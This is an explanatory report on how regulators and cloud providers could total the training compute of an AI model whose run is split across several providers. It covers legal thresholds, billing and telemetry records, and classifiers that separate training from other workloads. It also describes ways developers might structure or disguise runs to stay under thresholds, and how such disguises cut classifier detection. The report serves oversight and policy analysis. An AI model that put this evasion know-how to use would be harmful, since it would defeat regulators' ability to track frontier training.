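# Counting the compute of an AI training run split across several providers

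## Training compute, providers and split runs

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some laws and proposals place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train, such as 10^25 operations. Many developers rent hardware from compute providers, companies that hire out computing, usually as a cloud service. If a developer splits a training run across three providers, each has a record of only its own part, and none of the three records may show a total above the threshold. A split run can have ordinary causes, but someone still has to establish the total, preferably without exposing every customer's code and data.

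### What the number measures

A model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model processes examples. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) distinguish a chip's speed, measured in operations per second, from training compute, which is the total number of operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has covered. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a processor rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. At the same rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week. Real training needs more chips to finish in that time, because each is idle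 for much of the run until data arrives or other chips finish their work.

For language models there is a shortcut that requires no knowledge of the hardware:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the factor of six. For each token, a forward pass produces a prediction, using roughly two operations per parameter. A backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

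The European Commission (2025) gives a worked example in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. A language model has 3.8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP,

which is less than a hundredth of 10^25.

The formula leaves out some work, notably the part that grows with the length of the texts the model reads, but the resulting error is fairly small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6 per cent. Using the advertised size of a "mixture-of-experts" model as N causes a bigger error, because it overstates the total compute. Such a model uses only some of its parameters on any one token, so N must count only those active parameters.

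A compute provider normally doesn't know the model's parameter count (N) or the number of training tokens (D), but it knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. It can estimate the training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the rental time in seconds, the rated speed of each chip, and the share of that speed the customer achieved, which is often the uncertain term. The developer can estimate the same quantity from either N and D or the hardware, while an outsider usually has to start from the hardware.

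### Why governments count it

Governments are interested in training compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do harm in more ways. A language model's error in predicting the next token falls fairly regularly as training compute rises, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which the larger runs reach lower error, which tends to bring greater capability. Compute is also a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it afterwards. Training cost rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts small firms and university laboratories.

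Nobody in this literature treats training compute as a measure of danger. Erben and colleagues find that it poorly predicts performance on any single task. They also note that DeepSeek used about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model on later training to improve reasoning, which raised that ability out of proportion to the compute used. The Institute for Law & AI article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training compute every nine months, and points out that small models trained on biological or chemical data can be hazardous with a fraction of the compute. Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds to serve as an initial filter that picks out models for a closer look, with safeguards chosen using better evidence.

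*The Closing Window* (2026) describes two conditions that a compute threshold depends on. Training an advanced model must require large clusters of monitored chips, and models below the threshold must remain harmless. Split runs threaten the first condition. Even a regulator who could count the compute of every run would have to revisit the threshold, because counting does not keep models below it harmless.

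### How a run comes to be split

A developer that trains in its own data centre holds the whole record of the run. Few companies can afford the kind of installation this requires, such as xAI's cluster in Memphis, which reached 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in July 2024. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training and that other developers rent from them. This is a working assumption rather than a count, but it matters because ten companies can pool their records far more easily than a thousand.

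Electricity is the best-documented reason for spreading a run over several places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest runs at the time drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and that projections for 2030 reached 5 gigawatts or more. Few sites can get a connection of that size. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. A single provider may own all the data centres in a run, in which case it can still add up its own figures. A developer can also end up using several providers because no single one has enough chips free, or because a second one offers a better rate halfway through the run.

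A training run can be split in two ways. In a sequential split, the developer trains the model on one provider's hardware for a while, saves the parameters, and continues from there on the next provider's hardware. The logistics differ from those of an undivided run, but little changes technically, as Seferis and Fist observe.

In a parallel split, several sites train at the same time, each with its own copy of the model and a different share of the data. The sites periodically exchange updates so that the copies remain one model. This technique, called data parallelism, is routine inside a single data centre, where special high-speed links carry the updates. Methods that exchange updates less often have begun to make it workable over slower connections. A developer can also combine parallel and sequential splits, for example by having two sites train in parallel for a month before a third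 takes over.

If the developer in the Commission's example had trained the model on 2.0 trillion tokens at one provider and 1.3 trillion at another, the shares would be 6 × N × 2.0 trillion and 6 × N × 1.3 trillion, or about 4.6 × 10^22 and 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP. Allowing for rounding, they add up to the original 7.5 × 10^22. The arithmetic is the same whether the second provider took over from the first or worked beside it, because every copy in a parallel run has all N parameters and the tokens are divided among the copies. The billing dates show which happened, since one provider's bills begin roughly when the other's stop if the work was sequential, and both cover the same weeks if it was parallel.

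Adding the compute used at two providers is easy, but the total is meaningful only if both shares went into the same model. A customer with accounts at both may just as well be training two unrelated models.

### Compute structuring and the bank deposit

Seferis and Fist define compute structuring as splitting or modifying workloads to avoid regulation. A workload is a job, or a set of jobs, that a customer runs on a provider's hardware. Their definition covers sequential splitting, parallel splitting and masking, in which a customer disguises a training workload as something else, such as a scientific simulation or the everyday use of a finished model. Masking affects a different step of the count because it may keep the workload's compute out of the total altogether, whereas splitting makes each provider's figure too small.

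The term "structuring" comes from banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their cash into smaller transactions to avoid the report. The FFIEC, the council of US bank regulators that publishes the examiners' manual, quotes the federal definition of structuring. It covers transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the report. FinCEN's *Suspicious activity reporting structuring*, a ruling from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, gives the standard example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on several different days. Each deposit appears lawful on its own, but the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes the pattern an offence because its purpose is to evade the report.

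*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, made an early comparison between splitting a training run across providers and structuring, the practice of splitting bank transactions to avoid reporting requirements. The comparison holds up well in one respect but needs care in others. A developer might split a run to avoid reporting or because it ran out of electricity, and the provider's invoice doesn't record which, just as a bank's ledger doesn't record why a customer split a deposit.

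Under FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day across all its domestic branches. A training run lasts for months, and the compute that one provider can't see is at a competitor. Deposits of $9,900 on separate days never add up to a reportable transaction, so the law can reach them only if the customer intended to avoid a report. A threshold on a model's cumulative compute applies to the total regardless of why the developer split the work, so an overseer can count the compute without first establishing a motive.

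Unlike a deposit, a slice of a training run is of little use on its own. Someone has to join it to the rest by moving parameters or updates from one provider to another, which helps the overseer.

It is unclear how much structuring to expect. Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that an evader would need more than ten providers to stay under the threshold, and that even finding that many with enough capacity would be very hard, let alone using them unnoticed. The number depends on how much compute a provider may supply to one customer before anyone has to report it. The lower a regulator sets that amount, the more providers an evader needs. Kryś and colleagues think newer training methods have made parallel structuring significantly more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

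### One coordinator or many contributors

Policy writing often uses "distributed" and "decentralised" training as synonyms. Kryś and colleagues ask for a distinction, and they are right to do so for counting compute. In distributed training, a central body coordinates work across physically distant pools of chips. In decentralised training, a community contributes the chips and no central body is in charge. The chips can be similarly spread out in both cases. Their examples are GPT-4.5 for distributed training and INTELLECT-1, which many contributors trained over the internet, for decentralised training. xAI's Grok 3 is an example of the older arrangement, with one developer and one site.

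A run that one developer spreads over four cloud companies is distributed in this sense. The companies are suppliers, and the developer can report the total compute even if nobody else knows it. In a decentralised run, there may be nobody who can report the total. In the purest form of decentralised training, which no project had reached when Kryś and colleagues wrote, the participants' machines admit newcomers, check one another's work and carry on when some drop out, all without a central server.

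That prospect lends some support to a sceptical argument by Mueller, reported in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Mueller sees AI compute as ordinary distributed computing and argues that governing it across the board would require complete control over the infrastructure on which such computing runs, which he thinks is unrealistic at best. This is a persuasive objection to licensing every computer. It is a weaker objection to a rule that covers only the largest runs because, as Kryś and colleagues stress, training with less communication does not mean training with less compute. The decentralised models they describe had about 10 billion parameters. By the 6ND formula, a model of that size would have to be trained on some 170 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, several times the dozens of trillions that Erben and colleagues give for large developers. Decentralised projects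 may close that gap, but for now the run that most needs counting is one that a single developer splits across several providers, each of which knows about only part of it.

### What an overseer has to find out

The order of the questions matters because even an exact sum is useless if it includes the wrong operations or covers unrelated accounts.

1. Which operations count towards a model's total, and who has the duty to add them up?
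2. What can each provider tell about a customer's workload from the records it already keeps?
3. Could workloads at separate sites have trained a single model, given the connections between them?
4. Are the accounts behind those workloads under common control, that is, do they answer to the same person or parent organisation?
5. Which facts can a signed declaration establish, and which need a cryptographic statement from the hardware itself?
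6. How can competing providers combine their records so that every share of a run enters the total once, and only once?
7. If the total is still in doubt, which runs justify an investigation, and how little of the customer's work can the investigator look at and still settle the matter?

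## What the rules count and who must add it up

Four laws set legal thresholds based on training compute: the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Each counts the compute used for a single model, regardless of how many companies supplied the chips, and leaves the developer to add it up. Earlier, in the US, Executive Order 14110 set one threshold for models and another for computing clusters, and a proposed Commerce Department rule would have required cloud companies to report on their foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

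Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on narrower material. Reinforcement learning is training that adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high score. The AI Act uses "provider" for the developer that puts a model on the European market, but here the word still means a company that rents out computing.

| Rule | Threshold | Fine-tuning and other later training | Does location matter? | Who adds it up | Status in October 2026 |
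|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP per model | Included | Only in that the model must reach the EU market | Developer | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations per model | Included | Not part of the count | Developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations per model | Included | The model needs some link to New York | Developer | Takes effect in January 2027 |
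| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations per model | Included | Not part of the count | Developer | Takes effect in January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14110, models | 10^26 operations per model | Not stated | Not part of the count | Developer | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations per second | Not applicable | Yes, all machines in one data centre | Whoever held the cluster | Revoked in January 2025 |
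| Commerce proposal of January 2024 | A foreign customer's large training run | Not stated | Yes, through the customer's nationality | Cloud company, for its own hardware | Still a proposal when the order fell |

### The European total

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption, but must prove its case with evidence about what the model can do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that its guidelines on these rules are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so in practice they determine how compute is counted.

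The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so developers could avoid it if they were allowed to call each stage of training a new model. The European Commission therefore treats a model as beginning with the large pre-training run, the first long pass over general data. Any later work on the model by the developer, or on the developer's behalf, counts as work on the same model. Training split into sequential stages therefore produces one model with one compute total, regardless of who owned the chips at each stage.

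As a general rule, the developer must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including some that never touches its parameters. Suppose the developer has a model write private training texts, generates 100 and keeps the best 10. The European Commission wants the compute behind all 100 in the total. If the developer merges older models, or starts training from an older model's parameters, the compute that trained those parameters goes in too. (There is also a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which helps to show whether a model is general-purpose at all. For that one, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts.)

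Anyone estimating the total from outside also needs to know what the rules exclude. Developers may leave out evaluations, safety testing, and experiments that contributed to the model only through what staff learned from them. They may also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during reinforcement learning, and of a parent model that the new one learns to imitate (distillation). Recomputation, in which chips calculate intermediate results a second time to save memory, may be left out too.

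All of this excluded work uses rented chips, and an invoice may not separate it from the rest. Adding up invoices will therefore tend to overstate the legal total, even if every invoice belongs to the right developer. An overseer who counts only the jobs that look like training will instead undercount, because the law includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is ordinary use of a finished model.

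The European Commission accepts any method of estimation, as long as the figure is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. If a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the upper end is over the threshold. An overseer who calculated 1.02 × 10^25 for the same run would have reason to think that the duties apply, but no proof that the developer had been careless.

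When the number of chips changes during a run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. The guidelines have no special rule for several suppliers, but one is hardly necessary because the same method works whether the chips change within one data centre or between companies. Operations count equally at any numerical precision, so a developer who switches to faster, less precise arithmetic must still count every operation in full.

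Developers have to estimate their training compute before pre-training starts, since they must reserve the hardware in advance anyway. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, they must notify the European Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing how they reached it. If it is lower, they must keep monitoring their compute while the model is in use. A developer that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can classify the model as a systemic risk without the developer's cooperation.

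The duty to add up the compute falls on whichever company places the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. Hiring another firm to train the model or uploading it to someone else's repository does not shift that duty. For a consortium, the European Commission usually holds the coordinator responsible, but may decide case by case. These rules identify who is responsible for most split runs, but not for fully decentralised ones.

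When an unrelated company modifies a model, the guidelines normally make it responsible for the modified model only if its own training used more than a third of the original compute. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the test is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The duty to notify can therefore depend on the relationship between the companies, even when the total compute is the same. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the figure, and a second company adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The first company must notify if the second was working for it, but if the two are independent, apparently neither has to, because the first never reached the threshold and the second added less than a third of the original compute.

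The 10^25 threshold may also change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission can adjust the threshold, and a higher one would leave fewer compute totals to check.

### Three state laws with one definition

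The American laws set the threshold ten times higher. California's act, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" the developer applies.

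California's governor signed the act in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York and Illinois borrowed the definition. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect on the same date (McDonald Hopkins, *Big tech, meet big oversight*).

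Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes an earlier version of New York's law that covered models above 10^26 operations only if the compute had also cost more than $100 million. That version also covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The legislature removed both the cost test and the distillation rule. An overseer may regret losing the cost test, because a cloud company's records contain prices, while operations have to be estimated. But a cost test would have had the same trouble with split runs, since several companies would each have held part of the bill.

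The shared definition gives little detail on how to add up the compute. It has no error margin and does not settle how to treat discarded synthetic data, merged models or failed experiments, so two honest developers with identical runs could reach different totals. This won't matter for most models, because they are nowhere near 10^26, but it leaves room for argument about those that are close to it.

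Under California's definition, a frontier developer must have trained a frontier model, or begun to, and must also be someone who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary compute. A developer therefore can't wait for the last operation before deciding whether the law applies. The wording also seems to exclude a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model, since the firm itself did not use the 10^26 operations that went into training it. Illinois has no clause about intentions, but it also covers anyone who starts training a frontier model.

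The rules are harder to apply when a parent company spreads a run over several subsidiaries. All three laws define affiliates, but they use the definition to add up revenue. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million the year before. The compute test applies to a "person". In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that word includes a "group of persons acting in concert". The same phrase appears in the Assembly bill to amend New York's law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. California's act leaves "person" undefined. On the wording alone, Illinois could more easily treat cooperating subsidiaries as one developer than California could.

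The location of the computing matters little under these rules. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, and the Assembly bill adds "in whole or in part". But once a model has that link to New York, the definition has no exception for operations performed in Texas or Norway.

The largest practical difference from Europe is that California's law does not require developers to report their total compute to anyone. The transparency report that AGORA's text describes must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few other details, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The list does not include compute, and Illinois uses the same one. New York could require the figure, because the Assembly bill would have large developers file a disclosure statement containing whatever information the responsible office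 requires.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to all materials it reasonably needs. But the audit concerns compliance with the framework and reporting duties, and it applies only to companies the law already covers. A developer that miscounts its compute and wrongly concludes that the law doesn't apply to it therefore won't hire the auditor who might have caught the error.

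California's legislature anticipated at least part of this problem. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page says the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The act tells the department to aim for definitions that are simple, that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", and that let a developer know early whether they apply. The last two aims are hard to satisfy together, because a developer can use its planned total to tell early whether the definitions apply, but outsiders have trouble checking that total.

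### A threshold on models or on clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order provisionally defined such a cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

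The first threshold is a total number of operations, while the second is a speed in operations per second. A cluster running at a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At half that speed, which is closer to real training, it would need a little over three weeks. Such a cluster would have about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips, counting each at the 989 trillion operations per second that the European Commission uses in its examples.

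For a run split over several sites, let S be a site's maximum speed, U the share of that speed the run achieves, and t the time in seconds. The training compute is then

C = (S₁ × U₁ × t₁) + (S₂ × U₂ × t₂) + ...

with one term for each site. A model threshold applies to C, so dividing the work among sites leaves the result unchanged. A cluster threshold applies to S₁, S₂ and the rest one at a time, and t plays no part in it. A model can therefore exceed its threshold even though none of the sites that trained it had a cluster large enough to report. The reverse can happen too, because a very large cluster may spend all its time answering users' questions with finished models and train nothing.

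An advantage of the cluster threshold is that a data centre's owner can apply it without knowing what any customer is doing. The owner knows how many chips it has and how they are connected. It need not ask whether two accounts belong to the same developer or whether a job is training, and it can report before the first customer arrives. These reports give an overseer a register of places where a large run could happen, which narrows the search considerably, but the overseer cannot work out a model's training compute by adding up the capacities listed.

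The condition that all the machines sit in one data centre was probably the weakest part of the definition. The runs behind GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 did not meet it, since each was spread over several sites. A regulator could instead treat connected sites as one cluster, but it would have to decide how good the connection must be, and any fixed threshold will become outdated as training methods come to need less communication.

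### Duties on the developer and on the provider

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have brought cloud companies into the count. US companies that rent out computing would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report to the department when one trained a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Executive Order 14110 supplied an interim test for these reports that combined the order's two thresholds, requiring more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the single-site definition. The test suited split runs poorly, because a cloud company might not know the run's total operations and a run spread across sites might not meet the cluster definition.

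The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on training runs. The identity checks also rested on a January 2021 order on malicious cyber activity, which the revocation did not affect, so a later administration could resume work on them without starting over.

The state laws did not impose a similar duty on companies that only rent out chips. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's law as excluding companies that only use, license or host models developed by others. The California and Illinois definitions likewise depend on who trains the model or initiates its training, and a company renting out chips does neither in any ordinary sense. Little seems to have replaced the proposal at the federal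 level either. McDonald Hopkins described federal action on AI regulation as still absent in July 2026. This was a passing remark in a client alert, so it is better evidence that no such federal duty was in force than that nobody had proposed one.

Whether the duty falls on the developer or the cloud companies makes a large difference. Suppose a model needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations and three cloud companies each supplied a third. A developer subject to a 10^26 threshold would add the three parts and find that it was over. If the cloud companies had the duty instead, at the same threshold, each would compare its own 4 × 10^25 with 10^26 and correctly report nothing, so the model would go uncounted.

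The developer also knows things that no supplier can easily learn, such as which experiments failed and which synthetic data it kept. But it has a reason to prefer a low total, because staying below the threshold saves it money and scrutiny. A cloud company usually has no stake in its customer's legal position, and it already keeps records for billing. Those records are better as a check on the developer's total than as a replacement for it.

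For that check to work, cloud companies would have to report customers' computing use at a level well below the model threshold. In the example, a reporting level of 10^25 operations per customer would have produced three reports that somebody could match. It would also have produced reports on customers whose models the state laws do not cover, and lowering the level further would add more such reports.

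## What one provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* sorts what a cloud provider could know about its customers into five layers, from the name on the account down to the customer's code, and finds that providers already collect most of this information, but not the code and data. The finding rests on published privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, so some companies may collect more or less today.

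### The layers of provider data

A node is one computer in a cluster, usually with several AI chips.

| Layer | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | What it reveals | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who holds the account | Yes, customers can fake much of it |
| Billing | Chips rented, hours of use | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
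| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | Which nodes work together, and hints about the type of work | Yes, but the work probably slows down |
| Node measurements | Activity of each chip's cores, memory traffic | Some do | How much compute the customer actually used, and further hints about the type of work | Yes, but the work probably slows down |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | No | What the job is and which model it trains | Only relevant if providers gain access |

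Identity records can include government-issued documents, tax numbers and the time zones from which people log in. They help an overseer identify who is behind an account, but they contain nothing about compute.

Billing records are the most dependable evidence because the provider creates them itself. It assigns the machines and charges for them in units ranging from a second to a month. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can suggest that machines elsewhere are working on the same job. No major provider publishes its exact procedure for allocating and billing machines, so an overseer could not assume that two providers count an hour of use the same way.

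Providers measure their clusters to keep the service running. The network layout shows whether two nodes could have worked on the same job, and heavy traffic between them suggests that they did. A provider can therefore group chips by job without knowing what the chips are calculating.

Whether a provider can read node measurements depends on how the customer rents the machine. Many providers manage their machines through a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the customer's own, which lets them read a chip's activity. With a "bare metal" rental, the customer runs all the software, and the provider controls only the network and the building. A customer who rents whole machines for a large training run could have either arrangement. The measurements might also expose details of the customer's data, and Heim and colleagues want the terms of service to state clearly how providers may use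 the measurements.

By design, providers look at a customer's code and data only with the customer's permission, when the law compels them, or when they must to keep a cluster working. As a result, a provider normally can't identify the model a job is training. *Governing Through the Cloud* rejects routine access as unacceptable and suggests that trusted hardware might one day prove selected facts about a job instead.

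### Compute accounting

Compute accounting estimates how much computation a customer used, regardless of its purpose. The theoretical method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed achieved. The provider knows the first three but has to assume the utilisation. Assuming 100 per cent gives an upper limit on the computation the customer could have done.

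The empirical form replaces the assumption with measurements. Chips contain counters that record, for example, how many instructions they have executed. A provider that can read how busy each chip was, and for how long, can multiply those readings by the chip's peak speed and add up the results. A provider without access to the counters can use network traffic or power draw instead. Power is a rough guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so the provider would have to calibrate it for each type of device.

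An exact measurement, like the invoices, includes work that the law does not count toward the total. Heim and colleagues treat even the measured figure as an upper limit, because some of the operations may not have contributed to the job.

The same reasoning explains why a customer's total limits every job within it. Suppose a customer divided its rented compute among three jobs:

C(total) = C(1) + C(2) + C(3)

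None of the three can be negative, so none can exceed the total. Whether the customer trained one large model, trained three small ones, or spent most of the time answering users' questions with a finished model, no single job on that provider's hardware used more than C(total). A provider can therefore rule out most of its customers from the bill alone, without classifying their work. But the limit applies only to that provider's hardware, and the customer may have trained the model further elsewhere.

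### Five providers and one training run

Suppose a developer trains one model on the hardware of five providers. Each provider rents it 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The chips have a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, and the run achieves 34 per cent of it. Each provider's share is then

8,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × (7.776 × 10^6) × 0.34 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

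and the five shares add up to about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP.

| | Estimate at 34 per cent utilisation | Ceiling at full utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| All five providers | 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

The total is just over the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. Yet each provider could truthfully certify that the customer had not performed 10^26 operations on its hardware, and could not have done so even with every chip at full speed. An overseer who collected only these five certificates would not learn that the model had crossed the threshold. The overseer would need all five compute estimates, since four of them add up to only 8.4 × 10^25.

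The result is different for the European threshold of 10^25. Each provider's estimate is about twice that figure, and the customer would have passed it at any utilisation above roughly 16 per cent. If all the work was training for one model, one provider could tell from its own records that the European duties probably applied. Whether a single provider can tell that a split run passed a legal threshold may therefore depend on which law sets it.

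The ceiling also depends on which peak speed the provider uses. If the customer used a less precise number format that doubled the peak speed, the ceiling would rise to about 1.2 × 10^26, and the provider could no longer rule out a run above 10^26 from its bills alone. The safe choice is the rating for the fastest format the chip supports, though the provider can then rule out fewer customers.

A footnote in *Governing Through the Cloud* shows how much such assumptions matter. It puts the hardware needed for 10^26 operations at around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. With a peak of 990 trillion operations per second, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26, and about 38,000 would be enough. The footnote gives no peak speed, and its figure works out only if each chip's peak was nearer 630 trillion. Two honest providers could disagree by as much for the same reason,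 so an overseer should ask for the inputs as well as the answer. (The customer's rate of use, in operations per second, is another figure worth requesting, because it helps once providers compare records.)

### Telling training from other work

In the example, each provider's bill would look the same if the customer had spent the 90 days running a chatbot instead of training a model. Workload classification means trying to tell the two uses apart using technical records. The simplest method is to look only at the hardware. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought a customer who asked for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network was much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. The customer in the example would not stand out this way, because it has only 8,000 chips at each provider.

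To look more closely, a provider would check its measurements for signs of training. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, the chips in a frontier run should be steadily busy and communicate in regular patterns, with little traffic to outside networks. Low outside traffic is a less reliable sign when the run is split in parallel, because each site has to exchange updates with the others. The provider would first collect measurements from jobs it already knew to be training or something else, on each type of cluster big enough for a frontier run. It would use them to build a classifier, a program that sorts new jobs into those categories, and then compare the results with what customers had declared. Staff would follow up when the classifier's result was inconclusive.

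*Governing Through the Cloud* cites an accuracy of 95 per cent for such classifiers. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) reached that figure in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, using recordings of chip activity, memory use, temperature and power from MIT's SuperCloud computing centre. They cut each recording into short stretches, summarised each stretch by its average or its variability, and used standard machine-learning programs to identify what kind of neural network was running.

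The 3,430 labelled jobs in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) were all training jobs, covering ten families of networks. The 95 per cent figure therefore measures how well a program can distinguish one kind of training from another, not how often it would misclassify a busy chatbot as a training run.

There are other reasons to doubt that the figure would apply to frontier training. The researchers ran the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers would use. The machines held 448 older Nvidia V100 chips, two each, far fewer than the 8,000 chips at one provider in the example. Weiss and colleagues also divided 19,481 recordings from individual chips between training and testing. A job that used several chips produced several recordings, so the program may have been tested on some jobs it was also trained on,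 which would have made the test easier. Heim and colleagues point out that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) test whether an overseer can tell if a chip is training a model. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of Nvidia chip and read nine of the chips' built-in counters once a second. Their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time on runs it had not learned from. It mistook about 3 per cent of non-training work for training. If that rate held for whole jobs, a provider would wrongly flag about 30 of every 1,000 jobs that involved no training. A provider could demand stronger evidence before flagging a job, but it would then miss more real training.

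The classifier did worse when the researchers disguised training as something else. In the hardest cases, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, it caught between 43 and 87 per cent of disguises of a kind it had not been trained on. After it was retrained on examples of a disguise, it caught all disguises of that kind. Rahman and Tajdari say this matters for split runs, because the case for detecting compute structuring fails if customers can disguise their training from each host. They detected nearly all the training that used several chips at once, which is encouraging because a frontier run needs thousands. But their largest machines had eight chips, a thousandth of one provider's share in the example.

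The result also depends on the customer not falsifying the counter readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the operating system beneath them. That is reasonable when the provider manages the machine, but a customer renting bare metal also controls the operating system and could supply false readings.

A provider can avoid that problem by measuring from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models the classifier had not seen. Those models had 4 to 21 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which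 cut its speed by 28 to 69 per cent. A cloud company already has the physical access needed to install such probes, but fitting and maintaining thousands of them would be a lot of work.

### Reading the power meter

A meter for a whole data centre is much simpler to install and still shows some of the difference between training and other work. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months, while demand for finished models rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres which found that training left an operator only about 3 per cent of its power capacity to spare for extra machines, because chips in a training job reach their peak power together, compared with about 21 per cent when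 finished models were in use.

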